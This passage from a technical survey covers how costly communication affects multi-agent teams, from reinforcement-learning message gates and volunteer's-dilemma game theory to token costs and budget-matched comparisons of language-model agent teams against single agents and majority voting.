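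### Comparing learned policies fairly

A single result can't show how well a method trades messages for reward, so researchers need to train it with several message penalties or caps and plot reward against the number of messages sent. The plot can also reveal failed training. In Vijay and colleagues' search task, one version of CommNet succeeded 50% of the time with 89 messages. When trained with a penalty ten times larger, it succeeded 59% of the time with 25 messages, so training had probably not found a good policy at the lower penalty.

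Methods also need to be compared with simple baselines that send messages equally often. Vijay and colleagues compared several gates on a task in which each of two agents knows only the other's destination.

| Gate | Steps to finish | Chance of sending per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always open | 14.8 | 100% |
| ETCNet | 16.5 | 46% |
| Penalised gate, λ = 0.2 | 16.4 | 29% |
| Penalised gate, λ = 0.4 | 17.9 | 16% |
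| Random | 18.7 | 50% |
| Random | 22.2 | 30% |
| Random | 29.4 | 15% |

At a 50% rate, the random gate is only about two steps slower than ETCNet, whose results varied by six steps. At lower rates, the penalised gates do much better than random ones.

A gate that sends at random is a weak baseline. If an agent sends at random in a quarter of steps, the last message is three steps old on average, compared with 1.5 steps if it sends every fourth step. A gate that beats random sending may therefore do no better than a fixed schedule, so researchers should test against both.

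The silent baseline also has to be a good one. In Chauhan and Bera's vehicle task, the silent team trained by reinforcement learning never succeeded, but a scripted vehicle with no messages succeeded 24% of the time. Comparing learned messages with the silent team's 0% would overstate how much the messages help.

Results can also vary greatly between training runs. Chauhan and Bera estimated how much success increased when the receiver already listened at the start. Their estimate was 37 percentage points after 12 runs, 27 after 16 and 30 after 25, with a final margin of error of 13 points. With only five runs and the same variation, the margin would have been about 39 points, too wide to rule out zero effect. Researchers should also show the results of individual runs, because an average can hide that some solve the task while others fail.

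Training also has to last long enough. Chauhan and Bera's learned senders used only one symbol until about two million steps. One channel that looked like a failure at 38% success reached 98% by 13 million steps.

Finally, the methods have to count communication in the same way. Canesse and colleagues propose giving each agent a single bandwidth budget that combines how often it sends messages, how many rounds of messages it exchanges at each step and how long each message is. A fair count would also include any information agents exchange to decide whether to send, such as the beliefs in Kaman's rule.

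## When the sender pays and the whole group gains

Which agent pays for a message doesn't matter in a team that shares one reward, but it does when agents have private interests, for example because different companies own them. Suppose a message brings a benefit of *b* to each of *n* agents, including the sender, and the sender alone pays its cost *c*. The group gains if *nb* is greater than *c*, but the sender gains only if *b* is greater than *c*. If *c* is between *b* and *nb*, a self-interested agent stays silent even though the message would benefit the group.

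In the two-site example, suppose each robot keeps half of the reward of 10. When the load is at the unusual site, a warning from A earns each robot 5. If A cared about their combined earnings, it would send the warning at any price below 10. But if A pays the whole price and cares only about its own earnings, it sends the warning only at prices below 5. At a price of 6, A stays silent and the robots together earn 9 on average, instead of the 9.4 they would have left after paying for warnings.

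### A speaker that counts only its own gain

*Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 2001) describes how such an agent would choose its messages. The speaker predicts what the listener will do with and without the message, and finds its own best response in each case. The value of the message is the difference between the speaker's expected payoffs from those two responses. The value of communication in earlier sections had the same form but measured the gain to the whole team.

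In the paper's main example, two robots gather information. One observation point is worth 2, and another, behind some trees, is worth 4. Each robot's payoff is the value of everything the pair observes minus its own travel cost. That cost is 1 for the point nearer to the robot and 2 for the other.

The first robot knows about both points and is nearer to the less valuable one. It thinks there is only a 10% chance that the second robot can see the better point through the trees, so it expects the second robot to stay where it is. Without a message, the first robot's best plan is to go to the better point itself, for a payoff of 4 − 2 = 2. If it tells the second robot about that point, the second robot will go there, and the first can visit the nearer point for a payoff of 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, so the message is worth 3 to the first robot.

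The second robot's payoff also rises, from 4 to 5. If the message cost 3.5, the two robots together would gain 0.5, but the first would lose 0.5 and so would not send the message.

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee then replace the trees with a single tree, so that the second robot can almost certainly see the better point. The first robot now expects a payoff of 4.96 without a message and 5 with one. If messages cost 0.1, it sends nothing. But if the second robot announces that it can't see past the tree, the first robot's expected payoff without a message drops to 2. Telling the second robot about the better point is now worth 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, so the first robot sends the message.

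The announcement works as a question. A self-interested agent has no reason to answer just because another agent wants to know something, but it may answer if the other's ignorance would lower its own payoff. These calculations assume truthful messages and include only their immediate effects. An agent that expects to meet the same partner again might also answer in the hope of getting help later.

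### When several agents have the same news

If only one agent has a piece of news and *b* is greater than *c*, that agent has a reason to report it. If several agents have the same news and one report is enough, each would prefer that another agent send it. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) analysed games of this kind, in which one player's costly action benefits everyone.

Suppose *n* agents have all seen that a corridor is blocked, and each gains *b* if at least one of them reports it. An agent should report if nobody else will, and otherwise stay silent. If the agents can't agree on who should report, they may all use the same policy. *Let George Do It* explains that the game has only one such equilibrium, in which each agent reports with some probability *p*.

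An agent is willing to leave its choice to chance only if both options have the same expected payoff. Reporting earns *b* − *c*. Silence earns *b* unless all the other agents are silent too, so

*b* − *c* = *b* · [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)].

The probability that all the others stay silent must therefore be *c*/*b*, and the probability that nobody reports is

(1 − *p*)^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

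The table shows the results when a report costs a tenth of what each agent gains from it.

| Informed agents | Chance that a given agent reports | Chance that nobody reports | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | 2.3 |

The chance that nobody will report is higher in larger groups. Whatever the group's size, an agent breaks even on reporting when there is a 10% chance that all the others will stay silent. For that chance to remain 10% as the group grows, each agent must be silent more often. With two agents, each is silent 10% of the time, so both are silent 1% of the time. With ten agents, each is silent 77% of the time, so all ten are silent 7.7% of the time (77% of 10%).

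The group also sends more reports than it needs. Each agent earns *b* − *c* on average, the same as if it always reported the news itself, so it gains nothing from having other agents that could report it. These predictions apply to agents that calculate exactly and can't coordinate. In experiments with people, larger groups haven't consistently failed more often.

### Assigning, refunding and charging

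Suppose there are ten informed agents, *b* is 10, and *c* is 1. The last column of the table gives their combined payoff after subtracting the cost of every message.

| Arrangement | Chance that nobody reports | Average number of reports | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sender pays | 7.7% | 2.3 | 90.0 |
| All ten split the cost of each message | 0.6% | 4.0 | 95.4 |
| An outside fund refunds senders in full | 0% | 10 | 90.0 |
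| One agent is the assigned reporter | 0% | 1 | 99.0 |

With full refunds, all ten agents send the same news, so the group does no better than with no refunds once the cost to the fund is included. If the agents split the cost equally, the sender pays a tenth of the price, which is the best share for this group if everyone uses the same policy.

Assigning a reporter works better than any refund. No one has to enforce the assignment, because an agent that knows the others will stay silent earns more by reporting. But the news is lost if the reporter missed it or has a broken radio. A deputy could report if it hears nothing by a deadline, though the news would then arrive later. If *c* is greater than *b*, even an assigned reporter needs to be paid or compelled.

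The receivers could pay the sender. If a message costs 5 and is worth 1 to each of ten agents, the sender won't send it without help. If the other nine each pay the sender 0.5, the sender's net cost falls to 0.5 and everyone gains. However, receivers have to agree to pay before they know what the message contains, and some may refuse.

*Costly Communication in Groups* (Wilson, 2014) studied costs for both sending and listening. In groups of five, 220 people guessed which of two options was correct. About half received a private clue of varying reliability. Each person earned 100 points for a correct guess and 25 for each correct guess by another member. Before seeing their clues, people chose the confidence above which they would pay to send a message and the confidence below which they would pay to listen. The table shows the group's gain from communicating, after costs, as a percentage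 of the most it could have gained if messages were free.

| Cost of sending | Cost of listening | Predicted for self-interested players | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 25 | 5 | 20% | 36% |
| 5 | 25 | 31% | 9% |
| 25 | 25 | 0% | −28% |

People sent fewer messages than was best for the group. On average they waited until they were 78% to 87% confident before sending, depending on the costs, but the group would have done best if they had sent at 66% to 71%. When sending cost 25, though, they sent more than purely self-interested players would have.

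Contrary to the prediction, a high cost of listening did more harm than a high cost of sending, partly because people gave the messages they had paid for too little weight compared with their own clues. Charging receivers could therefore fund messages that they then use poorly. However, the listening cost in this experiment went to no one, so the results don't test a charge paid to the sender.

Wilson's own remedy is to subsidise communication with dues that everyone pays before knowing who will have useful information. In these groups, the best subsidies would leave senders paying an eighth of their cost and listeners paying half of theirs. Even then, the group could remain silent, because sending and listening are each pointless without the other.

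### People waiting for each other to speak

In *Speech Is Silver, Silence Is Golden*, Andersson and Holm (2013) observed people trying to avoid the cost of a message. Two players each chose which markets to enter. They earned 24 each if they entered different markets and 8 each if they entered the same one. They could chat for 90 seconds beforehand, and anyone who sent a message paid a single charge of 0, 3 or 5 for the round.

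The first message arrived after 2 to 7 seconds on average when messages were free, and after 34 to 42 seconds when they carried a charge. Nearly all pairs wrote to each other when messages were free, but with a charge, in more than half of the pairs only one player wrote.

If players had to decide simultaneously whether to write, this would be a two-player volunteer's dilemma. A message raises each player's payoff from about 12 to 24, so the formula predicts that both players will stay silent 6% of the time at a charge of 3 and 17% of the time at a charge of 5. Only 1% to 4% of pairs actually stayed silent. The 90-second window probably helped, because a player could wait and still write before time ran out.

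Average profits were between 21.5 and 23.6 when messages were free. They fell to about 20 at a charge of 3 and 18.4 at a charge of 5. Most of this fall came from the charge itself. Profits before subtracting the charge were about 22 in both cases, so waiting for the other player to write did only modest damage to coordination.

### When the option to talk is enough

Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, found an even larger drop in messages. In each of 40 rounds, two randomly matched people each chose between a safe option, which always paid 800, and a risky one, which paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. Before choosing, each could pay to send a message naming one of the options.

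| Price of a message | People who proposed the risky option | People who chose the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| No messages allowed | – | 42% |
| 0 | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |

A price of 10, a twentieth of the extra 200 that each player could gain, cut the use of messages by almost three-quarters. But people chose the risky option almost as often as when messages were free, and the differences in how often they chose it at prices of 0, 10 and 100 weren't statistically significant.

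According to Blume and colleagues, this happens because players can learn from a partner's silence. A player who doubted that her partner would take the risk could have paid 10 to propose it, so if she stayed silent, she probably expected both of them to take it anyway. At a price of 300, a message costs more than it could gain, so silence reveals nothing about her expectations. The figure for people who couldn't send messages is less certain because it comes from only three sessions, and in one of them most people took the risk.

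Silence may be harder to rely on in larger groups. Kriss, Blume and Weber (2016), in *Coordination with decentralized costly communication*, tested ways for a firm to split the cost of messages with its employees. According to Blume and colleagues, the groups had nine members and played a minimum-effort game, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone chooses. Suppose each player earns twice the lowest effort minus their own. If all nine choose 7, they earn 7 each, but if one chooses 1, the other eight lose 5 each.

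Even small costs sharply reduced the number of messages employees sent. When employees paid only a small share of the cost, they sent more messages and coordinated on high effort more often. Kriss and colleagues conclude that a large but partial subsidy can be the best policy under some conditions.

### Artificial agents with private costs

These experiments show that a small private cost can keep people from communicating even when they would all gain from it. Artificial agents may send messages at different rates, since they may interpret silence differently and don't share people's habits of conversation. For instance, the pairs in Blume and colleagues' study did well without messages only because each player drew the right conclusion from the other's silence.

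Dietrichson and Jochem (2014), in *Organizational coordination and costly communication with boundedly rational agents*, simulated much simpler players in a minimum-effort game. Their agents base their expectations on the previous round, choose whatever looks best for the current one, and occasionally make mistakes. An agent pays to send a message only if it expects the message to change the others' behavior enough to justify the cost.

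Under conditions like those in Kriss and colleagues' experiment, the agents most often ended up at the lowest effort. The simulation broadly matched the human results, although the exact price mattered less. Free-riding on messages therefore doesn't depend on human psychology. But these agents follow rules the researchers chose, so agents that learn their own policies could behave differently.

Dietrichson and Jochem also analysed two remedies. Requiring every agent to send a message led the group to the highest effort in the long run. Letting a single leader send messages helped only if the others found the leader credible and the leader expected them to follow. These conditions became harder to meet as the group grew.

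Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee also tested their method on artificial agents, in a simulation of two batteries defending against seven missiles. When one battery could send a message before each round of firing, average damage fell from 717 to 652. Messages were free, so the test supports the method for choosing what to send, but it doesn't show how often such agents would stay silent if messages had a cost.

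## What communication costs and gains in teams of language models

The agents in a team of language models usually work for one user, who pays for every token, so the agents bear no private cost for sending messages. They already share a language, so they don't have to develop a code as the agents trained by reinforcement learning did. However, the user pays for a message when one agent writes it and again each time another agent reads it.

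### Written once, read many times

A language model can use only its training and the text it is given for each call. For an agent to use an earlier discussion, its prompt has to include that discussion on every turn.

Suppose *n* agents each write a message of *m* tokens in each of *R* rounds. At the start of every round, each agent reads all the earlier messages, including its own. Together the agents write *nRm* tokens. In round *r*, there are *n*(*r* − 1) earlier messages and *n* agents reading them, so over all the rounds they read

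*m* · *n*² · *R*(*R* − 1)/2 tokens.

| Agents | Rounds | Tokens per message | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 300 | 3,600 | 14,400 |
| 4 | 3 | 600 | 7,200 | 28,800 |
| 8 | 3 | 300 | 7,200 | 57,600 |
| 4 | 6 | 300 | 7,200 | 72,000 |

Doubling the message length, the number of agents or the number of rounds doubles the amount the models write. Doubling the message length also doubles the amount they read, but doubling the number of agents quadruples it, and doubling the number of rounds increases it fivefold. In the first row, the models process 18,000 tokens of messages, of which only 3,600 are new and the other 80% are repeats.

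The number of tokens a message uses also depends on when an agent sends it. In a team of four agents that runs for three rounds, every agent reads a 300-token message from the first round in both later rounds, so the message uses 300 + 8 × 300 = 2,700 tokens in total. A message of the same length uses 1,500 tokens if sent in the second round and 300 if sent in the last. The fixed price *c* of earlier sections therefore fits these teams poorly, because earlier messages use more tokens and each extra agent increases the tokens used by the others' messages.

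This count leaves out the instructions and the task, which are sent with every call, and the final step of reading the last round's messages to produce an answer. These add to the bill, but reading is often cheaper than writing. If a token costs a fifth as much to read as to write, the 14,400 tokens of reading cost as much as 2,880 tokens of writing. Agents that read only the previous round's messages would read 9,600 tokens instead of 14,400. The next section covers other ways to save.

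### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, tested what teams gain for this extra cost. They gave single agents and teams the same tasks, prompts and tools, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The study covers six sets of tasks and 260 configurations, each combining a model, a set of tasks and a way of organising the agents. It extends a preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which originally covered four sets of tasks and 180 configurations. The expanded version of the preprint gives the most detailed results.

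The researchers compared five arrangements:

- A single agent does everything itself.
- In an independent team, three agents work in parallel without exchanging messages, and the system joins their outputs together without checking them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator gives subtasks to three agents and combines their results, over up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds to reach a consensus.
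- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message each other.

The table shows averages for each arrangement. A turn is one step of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Turns per task | Extra turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
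| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

On average, the three communicating teams succeed about as often as a single agent but take four to six times as many turns. With the same number of tokens, a single agent completes about three times as many tasks as a centralised or decentralised team and five times as many as a hybrid one.

Kim and colleagues also report the number of messages per turn. Multiplying it by the number of turns shows that all three communicating teams send about 11 messages per task, so the hybrid team's extra overhead comes from its agents taking more turns, not from sending more messages.

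*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. The expanded preprint defines it as an estimate, made from the agents' transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The figure of 17 for independent teams can't be a ratio of failure rates, because a single agent already fails on more than half of its tasks. When the preprint compares failure rates directly, the teams fail only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Both measures favour teams in which some agent checks the others' work, but the direct comparison is a better guide to how much difference users would notice.

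### How equal the budgets were

The journal paper describes the computing budgets as constant, but the expanded preprint gives inconsistent accounts of what was matched. It says in one place that the researchers matched the maximum number of reasoning steps, and in another that they matched reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. Its listed settings allow a single agent 10 steps, a decentralised team 27 and the three workers in a centralised team 45. The success rates and token efficiencies also imply that the centralised team used about three times as many tokens as the single agent.

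The teams therefore probably had more computation in total. Their losses despite this are stronger evidence against dividing the work. But a single agent might also have improved with a larger budget, so the teams' gains are weaker evidence for communication.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table compares a single agent with an independent team, whose members exchange no messages, and with a centralised team.

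| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Research on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work with 16 tools (WorkBench) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |

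Financial analysis divides easily into separate tasks. A single agent searched the news and company filings one after the other and ran out of steps before it had gathered enough information. In a centralised team, one agent could examine regulation and news, another the filings and a third the effects on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. This raised the success rate by 81% relative to a single agent.

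The independent team also achieved 20 of the 28 percentage points of that gain, or about 70%, so most of the benefit came from working in parallel. Exchanging messages with an orchestrator accounts for at most the remaining 8 points, and some of those may come from the centralised team's extra turns.

Crafting is different because each step depends on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall, which takes three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two assignments were unnecessary, since looking up the recipe is instant and every agent can already see the inventory. All four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on these tasks.

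Even there, the centralised team did better than the independent one, as it did on five of the six sets of tasks. Messages seem to help once the work has been divided, but they often don't recover what the team loses by dividing it. A designer can often avoid this loss by giving one agent all the information, unlike with the robots in earlier sections, whose observations were separate from the start.

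### When the single agent is already good

Kim and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. When a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. This rule correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 15 of 16 validation cases (94%), each of which paired a model with software or command-line tasks.

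Some of the averages don't fit the threshold. On office work, a decentralised team succeeded 66% of the time even though the single agent, at 63%, was well above the threshold. On command-line tasks, the centralised team did worse than a single agent that was below it. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each, so the success rate for one model and arrangement is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

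The statistical support for the threshold effect is weaker than the expanded preprint suggests. The preprint cites a *p*-value of 0.004, after accounting for correlation between results on the same set of tasks. But that value belongs to a term showing that tasks easier for one agent are also easier for teams. The term that measures whether extra agents help less when a single agent is strong has a *p*-value of 0.105. Its estimate shrank from −0.408 in the original preprint to −0.236 when the researchers added two sets of tasks. The journal paper describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

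Tests on three newer models fit the general pattern. On web research, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash were weaker alone but gained more, rising from 36% to 50% and from 34% to 48%. These comparisons are biased towards teams because they set the best of four team arrangements against a single agent.

The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts which arrangement will do best. It was right for 87% of held-out configurations, but it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three newer models. A designer with a new model would do better to test a single agent first than to rely on the formula.

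### How many agents

In the same study, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. The fitted curve predicts 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten, the latter about 22 times as many as for a single agent. Both predictions are extrapolations, because the main experiments had at most four agents. When Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

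*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar turning point in teams that build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, but total token use increased with every agent added. For example, eight agents using 10,000 tokens each would use more tokens in total than four using 15,000 each. The best team size depends on whether the extra agents improve the result enough to justify the total token use.

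### More agents, more answers or more thinking

A team might beat a single agent only because it generates more text. To find out whether the team's messages help, researchers have to compare it with a single agent that uses the same resources in other ways. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) distinguishes two such ways. The model can answer the same question several times independently and take the most common answer, or it can reason for longer before answering once.

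The token arithmetic gives a fair number of independent answers. Let *r* be the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. A team that rereads every earlier message uses as many tokens as

*k* = *nR* + *r* · *n*² · *R*(*R* − 1)/2

independent answers. If the task takes 700 tokens to read and an answer takes 300 to write, *r* is 0.3. The team of four with three rounds then uses as many tokens as 12 + 14.4 = 26.4 independent answers. Comparing it with one answer, as many studies do, gives the team a large advantage before any message has helped.

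The single agent and the team don't need exactly equal budgets. If a single agent does as well as the team with no more resources, the team has gained nothing over the best use of those resources. To show that a team does better, researchers must give the single agent at least as much. PACE applies this test separately to reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of samples and the use of tools, because a team can use less of one resource and more of another.

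Results that Choi, Zhu and Li published in 2025 show that whether debate appears to help depends on what it is compared with. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five answers 74.7%. The vote also took less computation than the debate, because it needed only the five answers from the debate's first round.

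Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed this study and eight others. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a vote over several answers. The team did not beat the vote in 53 of these. Across comparisons with votes or budget-matched single agents, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. The nine studies aren't a representative sample, since six were designed as sceptical tests of claims about teams, and one supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. They show that the choice of baseline can reverse a result, but not how often teams help in practice.

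The evidence on longer thinking comes mainly from *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), which gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. In the 96 comparisons that PACE includes, the single agent did at least as well as the team in 64, but the teams' average score was only 0.7 points lower. Half of the comparisons involve a single agent revising its own work in steps, which PACE doesn't count as communication between agents. Without those, the teams were 0.2 points ahead. Single agents and teams are therefore about equal on average, which still favours the single agent because it is simpler.

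In the PACE studies, teams gained 7.7 points when chains of reasoning were limited to 100 tokens, but lost 1.2 to 3.5 points with 500 tokens or more. A very small budget may not give an agent enough room to use its own reasoning well, so a test at one budget can be misleading about others.

PACE also includes a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Five copies debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds and answered 56.7% correctly, using an average of 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The difference is within the margin of error, but the experiment makes it unlikely that debate was more than about 3.5 points better than voting on the primary measure. If the team had stopped after the first round and voted, it would have used 78% fewer tokens and scored an estimated 0.8 points lower, a difference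 also within the margin of error.

Debate could add little here because all five agents saw the same question. In the formal models, agents that all see the full state have nothing to tell each other. A language model can't draw every conclusion from what it has read, so another agent may still point out a mistake, but the messages then serve as extra thinking. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests that communication is more likely to help when agents hold different evidence, when an outside check can reject wrong changes, or when different models make different mistakes.

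### Longer messages or more agents

A team on a fixed budget has to decide how long its messages should be as well as how many agents to use. Short messages leave out details, but long ones use tokens that could go to another agent. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) model this choice in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*.

In their simplest case, *N* agents each estimate the same number and send their estimates to one reader, who takes the average. Each agent uses *x* tokens to reason and writes a message of *m* tokens, which the reader also has to read, so the team costs *N*(*x* + 2*m*). The mean squared error of the average is

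*v* · (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N* + σ²(*m*)/*N*,

where *v* is the squared error of one agent's estimate, ρ measures how far the agents' errors coincide, and σ²(*m*) is the error that an *m*-token message adds.

Suppose the budget is 12,000 tokens and each agent reasons for 1,000. Let *v* be 1, ρ be 0.2 and σ²(*m*) be 100/*m*.

| Tokens per message | Agents the team can afford | Error from estimates | Error from messages | Total error |
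|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 250 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.43 |

The middle choice is the best of these. With ρ at 0.2, even an unlimited number of agents with perfect messages would still have an error of 0.2, because averaging can't remove the part of the error that all agents share.

The alternative is to give all 12,000 tokens to one agent. Suppose an agent's error falls in proportion to *x*^(−β), so that β measures how much it benefits from thinking longer. If β is 0.3, the single agent's error is 0.47 and the team of eight does better. If β is 0.6, the single agent's error is 0.23 and it does better than the team. A model that benefits more from thinking longer therefore gains less from teammates, even if they communicate well.

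### When a hierarchy loses the answer

A reader can take in only a limited amount of text. If it has room for 2,000 tokens of messages, it can read eight messages of 250 tokens, however large the budget is. More agents can take part if they form a tree, in which small groups report to a reader that passes a summary up to the next level, but each added level can lose more information. Liu and colleagues prove that a single reader that could see every message would never do worse than such a tree.

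They then consider yes-or-no questions, with each reader taking a majority vote over *b* messages. Let μ be the agents' advantage over guessing, so that they are right with probability (1 + μ)/2, and let γ be the share of that advantage that survives a message. While μ is small, each level of the tree multiplies it by

α = γ · (ρ + (1 − ρ)*g*),

where ρ now measures how often the agents make the same mistakes and *g* is the amplification from a vote among independent agents. With three votes, *g* is 1.5.

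A modest cut in message quality can make a hierarchy less accurate as it grows instead of more accurate. Suppose agents are right 55% of the time and ρ is 0.2. If messages are misread 5% of the time, γ is 0.9 and α is 1.26, so one level raises accuracy to 56.3% and further levels raise it more. If shorter messages are misread 15% of the time, γ is 0.7 and α is 0.98, so accuracy falls to 54.9% after one level and approaches 50% as the tree grows.

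A tree with α above 1 may still be a poor use of the budget. In the first case, tripling the number of agents multiplies their advantage by 1.26. Tripling the budget of one agent multiplies its advantage by 3^β, which is larger if β is above 0.21. Liu and colleagues prove that, however many votes each reader takes, the advantage of a tree like this can't grow faster with budget than that of a single agent whose β is 0.5 or more. They also show that the best message length never falls as the budget rises, if the number of votes per reader is fixed and accuracy hasn't levelled off.

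The model helps explain why teams can fail even when each agent is better than chance, but it covers a narrow kind of teamwork in which all the agents answer the same question and, in the tree, each message carries a single vote. The financial analysts gained by dividing a question into parts, and the equations represent that division only indirectly. The researchers tested the tree in simulations that followed the model's own assumptions, so the tests check the mathematics but not how well it describes language models. The cost of 2*m* per message also assumes that each message is read once, whereas agents in a long discussion may reread it many times.

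### How much the agents need to exchange

The least that agents have to say depends on how the task fits together. Three kinds of task show the range.

The simplest task is recall, in which one agent holds the answer. In a test from *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025), each agent receives some of the facts and has to reply "Not Found" unless it has the one requested. If ten agents each hold a tenth of the facts, nine of the ten replies are "Not Found". Those nine agents could stay silent instead, as robot A does when the load is at its usual site. One short message would then be enough, however long the list of facts is.

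Tracking a changing state takes more communication. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and ten agents each read a tenth of a long list of swaps. Only the first agent knows where the ball is when its part of the list begins. But each of the others can work out where the ball would end up from every possible starting cup and send those three results. A reader can then combine the ten reports in order to find the ball. The reports get longer with more cups, but not with more swaps.

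Looking up facts in several steps can force agents to wait for each other. To find the manager of Alice's teacher's neighbour, a team first has to find the teacher, then the neighbour, then the manager. If three agents each hold one of these facts, the second doesn't know whose neighbour to look up until it hears from the first. The agents can avoid waiting by sending all their facts at once, but if each has 250, a reader has to find the three relevant facts among 750. Adding agents doesn't remove this choice between delay and volume.

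An agent may also be unable to tell whether its information matters. PACE gives an example in which three agents each hold a random 0 or 1, and the answer is whether their sum is odd. Guessing the answer better than chance requires all three numbers. An agent that sent its number only if that number changed its own best guess would therefore never send it.

### Exchanging messages without combining the evidence

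Agents may not use the messages they receive, even when they receive enough of them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this on a task modelled on hidden-profile experiments with people, in which a group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know privately. Five agents, all copies of the same small Llama model, had to choose among four candidates. All five agents saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Six more criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of these. There were 200 versions of the task.

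| Arrangement | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Five agents with partial evidence vote | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Thirty calls with partial evidence vote | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Five agents with partial evidence debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Five agents debate, but receive messages from other versions | 24.8% | 34,819 |

Voting makes matters worse because most agents start with the wrong candidate, and a larger vote makes that candidate more certain to win. Debate did better than a vote that used almost the same number of tokens, so an equal-budget comparison would count debate as a success for communication. But a random choice would have been right 25% of the time, and one agent with all the evidence scored 92.5% with about a thirtieth of the tokens.

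The debate also did worse than one in which the agents received irrelevant messages from other versions of the task. Agents that heard four teammates name the wrong candidate abandoned that candidate 4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages were irrelevant. Some of the apparent benefit of debate may therefore come from disturbing the agents' first answers rather than from the evidence they exchanged.

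The evidence would have fitted into a few short messages, but all five agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases, so most debates lacked some of the evidence. A larger token budget doesn't fix this if the agents use it to repeat what everyone already knows. More capable models may share their evidence more reliably. However, DeepSeek-R1 14B, a somewhat larger reasoning model, got none of 50 cases right when the evidence was split among agents and all 50 right when one agent saw everything.

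## Cutting messages and tokens in teams of language models

A designer can reduce the number of tokens a team of language models uses by sending messages to fewer models, omitting some messages, shortening others, or having the models exchange something other than text.

### Choosing who reads whom

A team of six members who all read one another's messages has 30 links. AgentPrune (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) removes links that contribute little. It treats messages within a round and messages carried over to the next round as separate kinds of link. During training, each link has an adjustable weight that rises if the link tends to lead to correct answers. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AgentPrune looks for a simple pattern in the links and removes the redundant ones in a single step. The team then uses the remaining links for every new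 question.

Fixed links can't respond when an agent becomes unreliable partway through a task. Fan, Tognoli and colleagues (2026), in *TodyComm*, therefore choose new links for every round:

1. Each agent first answers the question alone.
2. After each round, a small trained network scores every agent from 0 to 1. It uses the agent's answers so far, the answers of the agents it read, and how far they differ.
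3. The system leaves out agents whose scores are well below average.
4. It ranks the remaining pairs by the product of their scores and adds links in that order. It skips any link that would form a loop or exceed an agent's limit on messages sent or received.
5. After the last round, agents with higher scores count for more in the final answer.

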